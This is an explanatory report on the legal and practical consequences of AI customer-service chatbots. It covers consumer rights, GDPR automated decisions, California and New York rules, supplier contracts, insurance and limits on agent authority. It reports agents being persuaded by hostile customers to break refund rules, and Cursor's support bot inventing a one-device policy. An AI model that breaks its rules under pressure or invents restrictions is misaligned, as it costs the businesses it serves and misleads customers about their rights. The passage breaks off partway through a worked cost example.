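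Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the long shared conversation had contributed, because a model can lose track of its instructions as messages accumulate. A shop's support bot normally starts a new conversation with each customer, which limits this risk. Anthropic also told Stern that the model had fewer safeguards than its public versions.

Andon Labs has since opened a shop in San Francisco where an agent called Luna handles hiring, stock and prices, and human attendants serve customers. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) described it in April. By September it had few customers and was losing money, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A shop can lose money without anyone manipulating its manager, so these losses are not evidence that Luna made concessions.

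### From simulations and pranks to real customers

Simulated customers do not behave like people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measured how far they diverged from human customers across τ-bench's 165 tasks, including in how they communicate and give information. *Lost in Simulation* concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for real ones. τ-bench's designers also wrote each customer's instructions so that the policy allows only one outcome. Real customers ask for things the policy doesn't cover, and an agent may do worse with them than it does on τ-bench.

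Tests with simulated customers could overstate or understate how often hostile customers talk an agent out of its rules. Most shoppers would give up long before a simulated attacker does. But a professional fraudster can try the same shop hundreds of times, keep what works and sell it to others. In the *TACT-Bench* tests, the model playing the customer sometimes refused to take part in the deception, and the researchers had to discard those conversations.

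Anthropic's staff and the journalists were unusual customers too. They knew they were dealing with an experimental AI, their employers had invited them to test it, and they risked neither prosecution nor a closed account. Some spent hours over a can of soda because they found it fun. Their success shows that a determined group could talk these particular systems out of their rules, but it can't be used to estimate how often ordinary shoppers would succeed.

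The largest unknown is how many customers try to talk the agent out of its rules. Suppose a shop's bot handles 10,000 conversations a month, and one customer in 1,000, or ten in total, pushes hard for a forbidden refund. At a failure rate of 28%, about three of them would succeed. If the bot also makes a mistake with 1% of its honest customers, that adds about 100 ordinary errors a month. For this shop, ordinary errors are the bigger problem unless the forbidden refunds are very large.

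That balance can change overnight. Once somebody posts a successful trick online, the number of attempts depends on how many people read the post, so last month's average can't be used to predict it.

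## What if a chatbot wrongly refuses a customer or invents a restriction?

A chatbot's refusal does not take away a customer's legal rights. In Britain and the EU, a false refusal can itself be an unfair commercial practice. But these protections usually help only customers who realise the chatbot is wrong, and the company may have little reason to look for the mistake. A shop will see the loss in its accounts if its chatbot wrongly pays out £100, but if the chatbot wrongly refuses to pay £100, the shop keeps the money and its records may show only a closed conversation.

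### Cursor's one-device policy

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, Anysphere's AI coding assistant, found that it logged them out when they switched devices. Fortune reported that customer support replied with an email from "Sam", which described the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy. eWeek quotes an email calling "one device per subscription" a "core security feature".

Cursor had no such policy, and Sam was an AI bot. A bug was ending sessions on slow connections, according to Particle.news' *Cursor AI's Support Bot Hallucination Leads to User Cancellations*. The bot's explanation was believable because many software companies limit the number of devices. The explanation could also have hidden the bug, since a customer who thinks a fault is deliberate has no reason to report it.

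Complaints spread on Reddit and Hacker News. AI Incident Database's *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")* lists subscription cancellations as a reported result, but there seems to be no public count of them. Co-founder Michael Truell wrote on Reddit that the policy did not exist. The company fixed the bug, announced refunds for affected users and began labelling AI-written support replies.

Nobody appears to have sued. A customer who believed Sam and bought a second subscription for her laptop would have had a claim much like Moffatt's against Air Canada, for the price of the subscription she didn't need. A customer who cancelled would have found it harder to prove a loss, because she also stopped paying.

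Anysphere had a strong reason to correct the error because it was losing subscribers over a restriction it had never wanted. Its customers were also programmers who compare experiences online. A shop whose bot wrongly refuses refunds one at a time has neither that incentive nor that kind of customer. Attempts to stop manipulation can add to these wrongful refusals. In the *TACT-Bench* tests, for example, the second model blocked some legitimate requests.

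### Rights that survive a refusal

Suppose a customer in Britain buys a coat with a broken zip. Under the Consumer Rights Act, she can normally reject it within 30 days by clearly telling the shop, and she does not need the shop's agreement. If she types "The zip is broken, so I'm rejecting the coat and want my money back" on day 5, and the bot answers that sale items are non-refundable, she has probably rejected the coat already. A shop that invites customers to raise returns with its bot would struggle to argue that it never received her message. The shop's terms cannot exclude this right, so a message from its bot can't either.

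The 14-day right to cancel an online order works similarly in Britain and the EU. A customer can cancel with any clear statement of her decision, but she may have to prove that she made the statement, so she should keep a copy of the chat.

A customer who only asks a question is in a weaker position. If she writes "Can I still cancel?" on day 10 and the bot says no, she has not cancelled. By day 15 the right has normally expired. The law extends the period by up to a year if the trader never told her about the right, but probably not if the checkout page described it correctly and the bot later contradicted it. She would then have to sue over the false answer and show that she would otherwise have returned the coat.

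If the coat is faulty, she can still ask for a repair or replacement after the first 30 days, and if that fails, for money off or a refund. In England she generally has six years to sue.

American law gives shoppers no general right to return goods just because they have changed their minds, so a wrongful refusal there will more often contradict the shop's own policy. Some federal rights have deadlines. A customer who disputes a credit card charge, for example, normally has 60 days from the first statement showing it to notify the card issuer in writing. In its 2023 report on banks' chatbots, the CFPB warned that a bot may fail to recognise that a customer is invoking a federal right. Such a bot might reply with general advice about checking statements, and the customer could miss the deadline even though the bot never refused the request.

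### When a false "no" is misleading

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive expressly bars traders from misleading consumers about their rights. It protects decisions about whether to use a right as well as decisions to buy. A trader can therefore break the law if its chatbot tells the owner of a faulty coat that sale items are non-refundable, even if she ignores the answer and gets her refund from staff. British law protects the same decisions, and the CMA's guidance applies that law to AI agents that handle refunds.

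These rules are harder to use against a bot that says nothing false but keeps sending customers back to the start. The directive forbids aggressive practices, and courts can take into account "onerous or disproportionate" barriers to using contractual rights, but the practice must also involve harassment, coercion or undue influence. A badly designed menu would rarely amount to that, although a company that kept the menu because it discouraged refund claims would be at greater risk.

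### Refusals as automated decisions

Data protection law offers another way to challenge some refusals. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

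Most wrong answers from a support bot fall outside the GDPR's article on automated decisions. A bot makes a decision about a customer when it looks up her order and rejects her claim, but not when it says generally that the shop doesn't refund sale items. The decision must also have a legal or "similarly significant" effect. Cancelling her insurance policy has a legal effect, but refusing to refund her coat arguably doesn't, because she is still entitled to the money. Under EU regulators' guidelines, whether an effect is similarly significant depends partly on how long it lasts and whether it excludes the person from something important. The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An insurer's bot that rejects a £10,000 claim for storm damage would very probably meet that test, but a shop's bot that refuses £100 usually would not.

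The size of the payment is not always a reliable guide. *Dun & Bradstreet*, a 2025 case from Austria, concerned a customer who was refused a €10-a-month contract by a mobile operator because of an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of how her data had produced the result. The court was not asked whether losing a €10 contract was significant enough, so the lower limit remains uncertain.

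The court's *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 concerned who makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score predicting whether a loan applicant would repay, and a bank had then turned the applicant down. SCHUFA said that only the bank had made a decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there could be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the agency would not have made a decision and the bank might be unable to explain the score. The court also read article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person has not objected.

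Suppose an insurer buys fraud scores from another firm, and its chatbot rejects every claim above a certain score. After *SCHUFA*, the firm that calculates the score may be making the automated decision. Article 22 would still apply if an employee confirmed each rejection without looking at it, because the guidelines require review by someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took the same approach in 2023, when it found that Uber's human review before deactivating drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic.

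Britain relaxed the rule in February 2026, when changes under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 began to let companies automate significant decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. The stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The company must still tell the customer about the decision, let her contest it and provide human intervention if she asks. A decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". A London insurer, for example, no longer has to show that its contract made automation necessary, but the customer whose storm claim it rejects can still demand a human review.

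The EU may move in the same direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording article 22 as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to digital laws. The new text would let a company rely on the contract ground even if a human could have made the decision. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree to the change. This usually takes more than a year for a proposal of this size, so the original wording probably still applied in early December 2026.

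### California's 15-minute rule

Two American measures instead give customers a way to reach a person whether or not the decision is significant. California's governor signed the first on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

The enacted text of *AB 1609*, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), requires businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual U.S. revenue to give customers a simple way to ask for a human during regular business hours. The business must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or to give her an appointment within one business day for a person to call or connect with her. Once she reaches someone, the business must try to keep each further wait to 15 minutes and her total wait to an hour.

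A business may not claim that its chatbot is human, and must clearly disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. A bot that signs its messages "Sam" would probably need this disclosure.

The statute has large gaps. The 15-minute limit does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail, so it would not have helped customers who wrote to Sam. The definition of services excludes those that offer a free option with a chance to pay later, which may exempt products like Cursor that have a free plan. The statute also exempts hospitals' health care communications and consumer reporting agencies. A business meets its duty of good faith if it has commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance, so a 40-minute wait is not necessarily a violation.

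Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so a customer cannot sue under it, though she keeps any other legal claims she has. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one.

### New York City's proposal

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed its own rules on 20 October 2026. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, explains that they would cover any company doing business in the city, and any customer service system in which technology handles all or "substantially all" of the communication. That includes old telephone menus as well as chatbots. The fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each later one.

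Companies would have to tell customers at the start that they are dealing with a machine. If a company offered no route to human help, the city would presume it was breaking the law unless it proved otherwise. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, the route must take a single step, such as pressing 0, and put the customer in a queue with an estimated wait. If staff are unavailable or the queue is unreasonably long, the company could choose from seven alternatives, including a phone number, an email address and a callback.

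Unlike the California statute, the proposal covers the answers a chatbot gives. A business would be acting deceptively and unconscionably if it promised customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably sent people to useless menus or gave them irrelevant or erroneous information. One mistaken refusal might not meet that standard, but repeatedly telling buyers of faulty coats that sale items were non-refundable could well do so.

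The rules were still a proposal on 17 November, two days before the public hearing, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The firm explains that the city needs them because the department cannot currently challenge a practice as unconscionable until it has made a rule about it, though a pending city bill would change that. Another pending bill, the POWER Act, would let residents sue companies over unfair business practices, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani to Introduce POWER Act Allowing New Yorkers to Sue* (2026).

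### Does reaching a person help?

A person will often spot an error that a bot keeps repeating. If a Cursor customer had reached an employee who knew the product, the employee would probably have corrected the bot's claim about a one-device policy in a single reply. Rick Chavez Zbur, who wrote the California bill, argued that customers need to reach a person who can understand what has gone wrong and help fix it (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, 2026). His office said in a later statement that automated systems often struggle with cases that need judgment or flexibility, and that delays can affect access to medicines and utilities.

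The enacted law doesn't require the human agent to be able to solve the customer's problem. In a letter led by CalChamber (2026), a business coalition had asked legislators to clarify whether any live representative would do, or only one "capable of resolving the issue". The final text defines a customer service agent as a person who provides customer service or support for the business. An agent who has access only to the chatbot's information and can't reopen a refund seems to meet that definition. Legislators also dropped an earlier requirement for a process to handle complaints from customers who could not get help.

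Involving a human may change little if that person is unable or unwilling to fix the problem. In Moffatt's case, an Air Canada employee admitted the chatbot's error, but the airline still refused the refund.

Other critics thought the bill was too demanding. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticized the five-minute limit in an earlier version as too rigid. A short deadline can indeed encourage a company to hire people who answer quickly but can do nothing else. Most customers would benefit more from an appointment the next day with someone who can issue the refund than from an immediate apology. The final law allows such appointments but doesn't require them.

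On balance, the rules are useful but incomplete. California's rules cover many ordinary refunds but don't require the human agent to have the power to grant them. Even an agent without that power may recognise that the bot's answer was wrong and tell the customer so, which gives her a reason to complain further and evidence to support her complaint. The European rules on automated decisions come closer to real redress because the human reviewer must be able to change the result, but they rarely cover an ordinary refund.

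New York's proposed records have a similar weakness. At least once a year, companies would count how many conversations ended without a transfer to a human and how many involved a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second figure could reveal a bot that repeatedly fails to help customers. But as Chatbots Behaving Badly points out, a customer who gives up for good looks the same in these counts as one whose problem is solved, and the required logs do not show whether a person corrected the error.

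### Why courts seldom see these cases

All of these routes depend on somebody noticing the mistake. The error was obvious in Moffatt's case because the airline refused what its bot had promised in writing, but a customer whom a bot wrongly refuses sees nothing to suggest that another answer was possible. If a shop's bot wrongly refuses 100 customers a month and 20 of them ask for a person, the other 80 get nothing, even if staff correct every error they see.

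Customers who do notice the error have little reason to sue. Moffatt's tribunal fees came to $125, which is more than many disputed refunds are worth, and a customer who loses does not get the fees back. If a customer has a well-founded complaint worth £100, the company will also usually pay, which ends the dispute without a ruling and may leave the bot unchanged for the next customer.

A public authority can pursue a loss too small for any individual to pursue. The Hungarian cable subscriber who received the wrong date from UPC lost only about €18, but his case reached the EU's highest court because a consumer authority fined the company and the company challenged the fine.

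## Who bears the loss among customer, company, software supplier and insurer?

The company that offers the chatbot usually bears most of the loss. Warnings and small print rarely shift it to an honest consumer, the company can recover little of it under its contract with the software supplier, and insurers are unlikely to pay for an isolated small claim.

Suppose a cookery school in England charges £5,000 for a course and gives a full refund to anyone who cancels at least 30 days before it starts. Six weeks before the course, a student who may not get time off work asks the school's chatbot about the deadline, and it tells her she has until a week before the start. She cancels ten days before the start. The school can no longer fill her place, so it keeps her money. She would have cancelled in time if the bot had answered correctly, so the false answer cost her £5,000.

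The school rents the bot from a supplier, which runs it on a developer's language model. If the 30-day rule is valid and the school was careless, the school has to compensate her unless a notice or contract term protects it.

### What a notice beside the chat can do

The mildest notice tells customers that they are talking to AI. The law firm Cooley explains that the CMA wants businesses to be open about this. But the notice gives the school little protection, because it doesn't tell the student that the answer might be wrong or that the school might not honour it. The notice takes away none of her rights, so unfair-terms law doesn't prevent the school from using it.

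A warning that answers may be wrong gives the school more protection. In *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability*, Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) advise companies to give one, and to add that any views the chatbot expresses are not the organisation's. How far a warning weakens the student's claim depends on its wording. If "AI can make mistakes" appears under every reply, it gives her no particular reason to doubt the deadline. A line directly below the answer, telling her to confirm the deadline in her booking and linking to it, is much stronger, because she could check in a minute and has £5,000 at stake. A court might then decide that she had relied on the bot unreasonably, or that she was partly at fault. If it put her share of the blame at 40%, the school would owe her £3,000.

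Under the Consumer Rights Act, a term or notice is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in the parties' rights, to the consumer's disadvantage. The test applies to notices meant to limit a trader's liability. A specific warning that helps the student find the right deadline should pass easily. The school would have more trouble if it used a general warning to argue that it owed customers no care.

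### A term that nothing the bot says is binding

The school might instead rely on its terms and conditions, which the student accepted when she booked. Suppose one term provides that the chatbot's statements don't bind the school. If she never read that term, it can't have made her trust in the chatbot unreasonable.

The term is also open to challenge under the Consumer Rights Act, which lists types of terms that may be unfair. One entry covers terms that limit a trader's duty to honour commitments made by its agents, or that make its commitments depend on a formality. A chatbot is not an agent in law, but the same concern applies because the student dealt with the assistant that the school gave her. A term that requires staff to confirm every answer in writing would be a formality covered by that entry. Terms on the list are not automatically unfair, but the school would need a good reason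 for its term.

Section 50 of the Act is a bigger obstacle because it could make the bot's answer a term of the contract. It covers decisions customers make after buying as well as the purchase itself, so it could apply to the student's decision to wait. The school can't exclude this liability in its terms, but anything it told her "on the same occasion" can qualify the bot's answer. A warning next to the answer might therefore protect the school, but small print from the day she booked would not.

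A notice that only staff can agree to refunds could make a promise by the bot unenforceable, as the coat shop's notice about discounts did, but it gives the company little protection if the bot makes a false statement. The student asked what the school's rule was rather than requesting a special favour, and she could not have learned from such a notice that the answer was wrong.

Business customers have less protection. If a restaurant had booked the course for its chef, the school's term would only have to be reasonable, and a court would consider the two sides' bargaining power. The United States has no general equivalent of the British fairness test. Courts there often enforce online terms if the customer had fair notice of them and accepted them, unless the terms are extremely one-sided. But small print generally does not protect a company from the FTC if the main message is misleading.

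### Can a company invite questions and disown the answers?

A support bot is useful only if customers act on its answers. A school, for example, saves staff time when a student believes the bot and doesn't telephone. A warning strong enough to make all reliance unreasonable would amount to telling customers not to use the bot, and few companies would display one. A company that uses a weaker warning keeps the savings, while its customers bear the losses from the bot's errors.

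On the other hand, people sensibly use sources they know are imperfect. A quick answer that is usually right, with a link to the binding rule, may suit a student better than half an hour on hold. A school that tells students the answers may be wrong has not tricked them.

The argument against letting a company disown its chatbot's answers applies to blanket disclaimers but not to specific ones. From a warning about cancellation deadlines, a customer can learn which answer to check and where, but she can follow a warning that covers everything only by ignoring the chatbot. Air Canada's chatbot included a link to the correct page in its reply, but the company didn't tell Moffatt to check the answer against it.

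### What the supplier's contract gives back

Suppose the school has paid the student and now wants the £5,000 back. It may first struggle to show that anyone broke a contract. AI vendors typically give no warranty, or contractual promise, about how their products will perform, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper by the Washington think tank CSIS that cites the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re. Without a warranty, a false answer is not necessarily a breach. Under its *Service Terms*, OpenAI goes further with test versions, supplying them "as-is" and disclaiming all warranties as far as the law allows, including fitness for a particular purpose.

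An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss from a particular kind of claim. CSIS reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all indemnify business customers against intellectual property claims. That would help the school if a publisher sued it because the bot had copied a recipe from a cookbook, but it would not cover the student's refund.

Even if a school proves a breach, the contract will cap what it can recover. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the twelve months before the event. *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks contract changes, quotes a similar limit from Cohere, another model developer. If the school pays £200 a month under such a contract, it can recover at most £2,400 of the £5,000. The limit usually applies to all claims together, so a claim over a second misled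 student would not raise it.

Anthropic's terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, also exclude indirect and consequential losses, with some exceptions. Lawyers could dispute whether compensation paid to a customer is such a loss. English law treats a loss that follows naturally from the breach as direct, so a refund to a misled customer is arguably a direct loss.

The school has a better chance against the supplier that set up the bot, because a business that provides a service in England must normally use reasonable care and skill. If the school sent the new 30-day rule and the supplier left last year's terms in the search index, the supplier was probably careless, but if the school never sent the rule, the school is at fault. The claim is hardest if the index was correct and the model still wrote "a week", because the school would then have to show that a careful supplier would have prevented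 the error, perhaps by inserting the deadline from a fixed record.

English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap on liability, or exclusion of it, in a supplier's standard terms. That protection may not apply if foreign law governs the contract.

The supplier may be unable to pass the loss on either. A&O Shearman describes companies between the model developer and the customer as the "squeezed middle", because they may owe more to those below them in the supply chain than they can recover from those above. Some can negotiate, and Cooley recommends that businesses seek commitments from AI providers instead of assuming that a product complies with consumer law. The most useful commitment for the school would be an indemnity, with a separate and higher cap, for compensation it pays when the bot misstates a rule the school had correctly supplied. A cookery school probably won't get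 that, though a hotel chain might. CSIS reports that even large companies accept terms from the few leading developers that they would refuse from other vendors.

### Why the company still has to pay the customer first

None of these limits affects the student, because she did not agree to them. The school's contract with its supplier settles only what those two owe each other. The Hamm court likewise held the beauty clinic responsible even though another firm had built its bot, and the CMA interprets British consumer law the same way.

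English law offers a second way to share the loss. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, someone who has paid compensation can seek a share from anyone else liable for the same damage. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin give the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's example of a hospital trust that harms a patient by using a defective diagnostic tool. The trust can't defend itself against the patient's claim by blaming the developer, but it can then claim a contribution from the developer, subject to any contract between them.

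The school's claim would be weaker because it would have to show that the supplier or developer was itself liable to the student. English courts rarely impose a duty of care for purely financial losses unless the defendant took on responsibility towards the person who suffered them, and the student had probably never heard of either company.

The Taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models are unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or poorly tested uses, according to A&O Shearman. Customer support is a foreseeable use, since OpenAI's services agreement expressly lets businesses build its models into applications for their own users, and Anthropic publishes a guide to making support bots. But a developer may not know a particular school's refund rule, and a court would probably expect the school to check the bot's answers about it.

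### Would an ordinary insurance policy pay?

Most business insurance policies were written before companies used language models, and none clearly covers a chatbot's false answer. Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology* explains that cyber insurance normally covers security incidents and data breaches, and giving a customer the wrong deadline is neither. General liability insurance mainly covers injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation.

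Professional indemnity insurance, called errors and omissions (E&O) insurance in the US, is the most likely to help because it covers financial losses caused by mistakes in a business's services. The insurer Chubb writes in *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* that incorrect advice from a model may still be an E&O loss. The school would need a policy that covers customer service as well as teaching. If the school paid the student out of goodwill before telling its insurer, the insurer might refuse to reimburse it.

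"Silent AI" is insurers' term for cover that exists only because a policy doesn't exclude AI (Lyons, *Arising Out of AI?*, 2026). Many American insurers are now preparing to end it. In January 2026 ISO, a company that drafts standard policy wording, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. These remove cover for injury, property damage and advertising-related claims from general liability policies (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). The exclusions would make little difference to the school, because general liability policies would rarely have paid for a lost refund anyway.

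Another exclusion specifically targets chatbots. The American insurer W.R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion in 2025 for several kinds of policy, including E&O. Hopkins (2026), in *AI and Policy Wordings*, showed insurers at Lloyd's of London an absolute exclusion with closely matching language, which bars claims arising from "promises, or agreements actually or allegedly made by a chatbot", along with representations and warranties. Under that wording, the insurer would not pay the student's claim, and the school would probably have to fund its own defence.

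It is unclear how many companies have lost cover. CSIS cites a news report from April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage, and says over 60 insurers filed for exclusions during the year. But an insurer may get approval for an exclusion and never use it. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to apply its own.

### The cover launched at Lloyd's

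In May 2025, some insurers at Lloyd's, a marketplace where separate insurers take on risks, often together, began backing a policy for AI errors sold by the start-up Armilla. It covers damages and legal fees if a customer sues over an AI tool that underperforms, according to *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a Financial Times article that Armilla republished.

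The insurer pays only if it judges that the tool has fallen below the standard expected at the start, for example by giving correct information 85% of the time instead of 95%, so a single mistake does not trigger a payment. If the school's bot was right 95% of the time when Armilla assessed it and still is, the wrong answer it gave the student was one of the expected 5%, and the school would bear the £5,000 loss.

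That design is reasonable because a company can budget for a steady rate of error but not for a sudden fall in accuracy. It also makes the policy less useful than it might sound. Armilla said it would have covered Air Canada's loss if the airline's chatbot had performed worse than expected, but nothing in the tribunal's decision suggests that the chatbot had got worse. It may have given the same wrong answer since its launch.

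Other insurers offer broader wording. In June 2026 the specialist insurer CFC announced explicit AI cover in seven of its policies, including professional liability, and listed hallucination among the risks it would address (CFC, 2026). Testudo designed a policy for customers' financial losses from misstatements in AI output, and named companies with customer service chatbots among its likely buyers (Big "I", *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). Hiscox extended its professional indemnity cover for technology firms to those that build AI models for clients (Delaney, 2025, *Hiscox adds affirmative AI cover to PI offering for technology firms*). That cover could help a supplier pay what it owes the school.

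A policy's limits matter as much as its wording. A broker told the Financial Times that a general policy covering up to $5 million might pay only $25,000 for AI-related liabilities. Three or four losses the size of the student's would use that up. The policyholder also pays the first part of each claim, called the excess. With an excess of £10,000, the school would recover nothing for one student's claim, even if its policy clearly covered chatbots.

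Insurance is more useful when a bot repeats the same error. Suppose a holiday company's bot gives 200 customers the wrong deadline and each loses £5,000, a total of £1 million. The company's policy has a £10,000 excess. If the policy treats the losses as one claim, the insurer pays £990,000. If it treats them as 200 claims, the insurer pays nothing because each claim is smaller than the excess. A company that buys cover for a chatbot should therefore check how the policy groups related claims before it considers the total limit.

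Insurers worry about repetition on a larger scale. Lyons describes how AI can turn one mistake into thousands of identical claims. If many companies use the same model, one fault could affect all of them at once, and insurers rely on most policyholders not having losses at the same time. This concern is more serious for a defect in a model than for the school's refund rule, which no other company shares.

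### Who should bear the loss?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that a loss should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose a large school's chatbot has 10,000 conversations a month, and in one of them a student loses £5,000 because the bot gave a false answer about a cancellation deadline. The school could prevent this for £500 a month by having the bot take deadlines from a fixed record. If each of the 10,000 users instead spent five minutes checking the bot's answer, that would take about 833 hours a month, worth £12,500 at £15 an hour. But if students bear the loss, the school has little reason to spend the £500.

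The company also gains from the bot and can spread the cost of its errors. A £5,000 loss comes to 50p per conversation for the school, but the student would have to pay all of it herself.

These figures do not always support making the company pay. If only 200 of the 10,000 users ask about cancelling, and all of them follow a well-placed link to check the deadline, they would spend about 17 hours in total, worth £250. That is cheaper than the fixed record. Courts should therefore give companies some credit for specific warnings that customers can easily act on. Only the company can write those warnings, so it still needs a reason to write them.

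Small companies can't test a language model thoroughly. A school whose chatbot has 300 conversations a month would probably miss an error that occurs once in 1,000 conversations. A supplier with 500 such clients handles 150,000 conversations a month and would see about 150 of these errors if it checked. It can also fix the fault for every client at once. This is a good reason to make suppliers share the loss with the school. It doesn't justify leaving the loss with the customer, here a student, who knows less than either of them. The school can at least test whether the chatbot states its refund rule correctly, because it knows the right answer.

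If companies could bargain freely, the school could compensate the student and then recover from the supplier any losses the supplier was better placed to prevent. Standard contracts largely stop this. CSIS argues that these contracts shift risk onto small businesses and consumers, and quotes a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that found the same pattern in the UK.

The missing warranty is probably a bigger problem than the cap. Even with liability capped at one year's fees, a supplier with 500 clients each paying £200 a month could owe up to £1.2 million, its entire annual income from them, if the same fault affected them all. That is a strong incentive to fix the fault. But the supplier owes them nothing without a warranty or a finding of carelessness.

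Insurers could provide some of the missing incentive to make bots safer by testing them and charging less for safer ones, much as fire insurers encouraged safer buildings. At present they know too little to do this. CSIS explains that companies with the riskiest AI are the keenest to buy cover, and that a company may become careless once insured. An insurer can't guard against either problem unless it can see how its policyholders use AI. A supplier's insurer could examine one system used by hundreds of companies, which would be far cheaper than examining each company's bot separately.

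CSIS also warns that for many businesses an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. That seems too strong for ordinary support bots, since a shop that risks a few hundred pounds a month in mistaken refunds can pay them out of its savings on staff. The warning fits a small travel agent better, because its bot could misstate the same deadline to 50 customers before anyone noticed. At £5,000 per customer, the agent would owe £250,000. If that bankrupted the agent and no insurer covered the claims, the customers would bear most of the loss.

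## How should an organisation limit what an AI agent can commit it to?

An organisation should enforce its limits in the software that pays refunds and confirms orders, and tell customers which promises it will honour. Staff should approve a payment when the likely cost of a mistake exceeds the cost of checking. A limit written only in the agent's prompt is much weaker, because the model may not follow it and the customer can't see it.

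### A £50 cap in the prompt or in the payment system

Suppose the coat shop wants staff to approve any refund above £50. This is an authority limit, a cap on what an agent may agree to or carry out without human approval. The shop can write "Never refund more than £50" in the bot's prompt. The bot will usually comply, but in the *TACT-Bench* tests persistent customers often got agents to break rules like this. The shop can also put the cap in its refund function. If the model requests £100, the function returns an error and sends no money. The customer's arguments can't change the result, because the function reads only the order number and the amount.

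*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) recommends relying mainly on controls like the refund function. Instructions in ordinary language are useful for describing a task, according to the paper, but too ambiguous and too easy to attack to be the only control. A language model can turn a plain instruction into a machine-readable rule, which a person checks before it takes effect. However, the person may miss a small error in a long rule.

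The cap has to cover every way of giving money away. A bot that can't refund £100 might still issue a £100 gift card, or refund £50 twice. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes a similar problem with a shopping agent allowed to spend $300 a month on groceries. After a few purchases, the next may take the total over the limit, even though the card is valid and the grocer has done nothing wrong. The coat shop therefore needs to limit the total for each order as well as each payment.

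Some rules depend on facts that software can't check. The refund function can confirm that a customer paid £100, but not that her coat arrived torn. This is probably one reason fixed rules in code helped only somewhat in the *TACT-Bench* tests. When a customer reports damage like this, the shop can ask for a photograph or a courier's record, or send the case to staff.

In the Canadian Auto Dealer editorial on BMW Toronto's chatbot, Todd Phillips argues that "authority must match risk". He would let a system book appointments with little oversight, but not make a binding purchase offer, approve credit or change a contract without defined controls and human approval. Blycha and colleagues argue for such controls on legal grounds. In their view, published incidents have made it foreseeable that agents will exceed their instructions, so a responsible director could not approve an agent without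 a way to restrict and revoke its authority. They rely on general negligence and company law, and a court might not go that far, but a company whose only limit was in a prompt would be in a weak position to dispute this in court.

### Why customers need to see the limit

The refund function limits what the bot can pay but not what it can promise. Suppose the bot promises a customer £100 on day 40 if she posts her coat back, and the function then blocks the payment. The shop probably still owes her the £100, because a limit she didn't know about does not remove the bot's apparent authority.

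A notice beside the chat can prevent this. It might say, "Our assistant can refund up to £50. Staff must approve anything more." Publishing the limit may attract false claims just below it, so the shop might prefer, "We have agreed to your refund when you receive a confirmation with a reference number." The customer can then recognise a real commitment without knowing the cap. But British law treats with suspicion any term that makes a trader's commitments depend on a formality. The shop would face less legal risk if its software sent the confirmation within seconds for refunds within the cap, and staff dealt promptly with the rest.

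The shop can also stop the model from writing the promise. When the refund function approves a payment, the software can insert a fixed sentence that states the amount. This is more reliable than filtering the model's replies, since a filter may miss an unusual wording.

A £50 cap on what a shop's bot can pay out does not limit the customer's rights. If a customer validly rejects a faulty £100 coat, the bot has to pass her claim to staff and must not tell her that £50 is the most she can have. The shop should also limit the bot's power to refuse claims, for example by requiring staff to confirm every refusal of a faulty-goods claim above £50.

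Payment caps also do not stop a bot from giving false information, such as the wrong deadline that the cookery school's bot gave. A bot should take facts such as deadlines from a fixed record.

### When does human approval pay for itself?

The figures in this example are invented for illustration. The shop's bot has 100,000 conversations a month, and 20,000 of them end in a refund. Of these refunds, 16,000 are for £50 or less and 4,000 are larger. The bot wrongly approves 2% of each group. A wrong small refund overpays by £20 on average, and a wrong large one by £150. An employee takes five minutes to check a refund, which costs £1.50 at £18 an hour, and catches 90% of the wrong ones.

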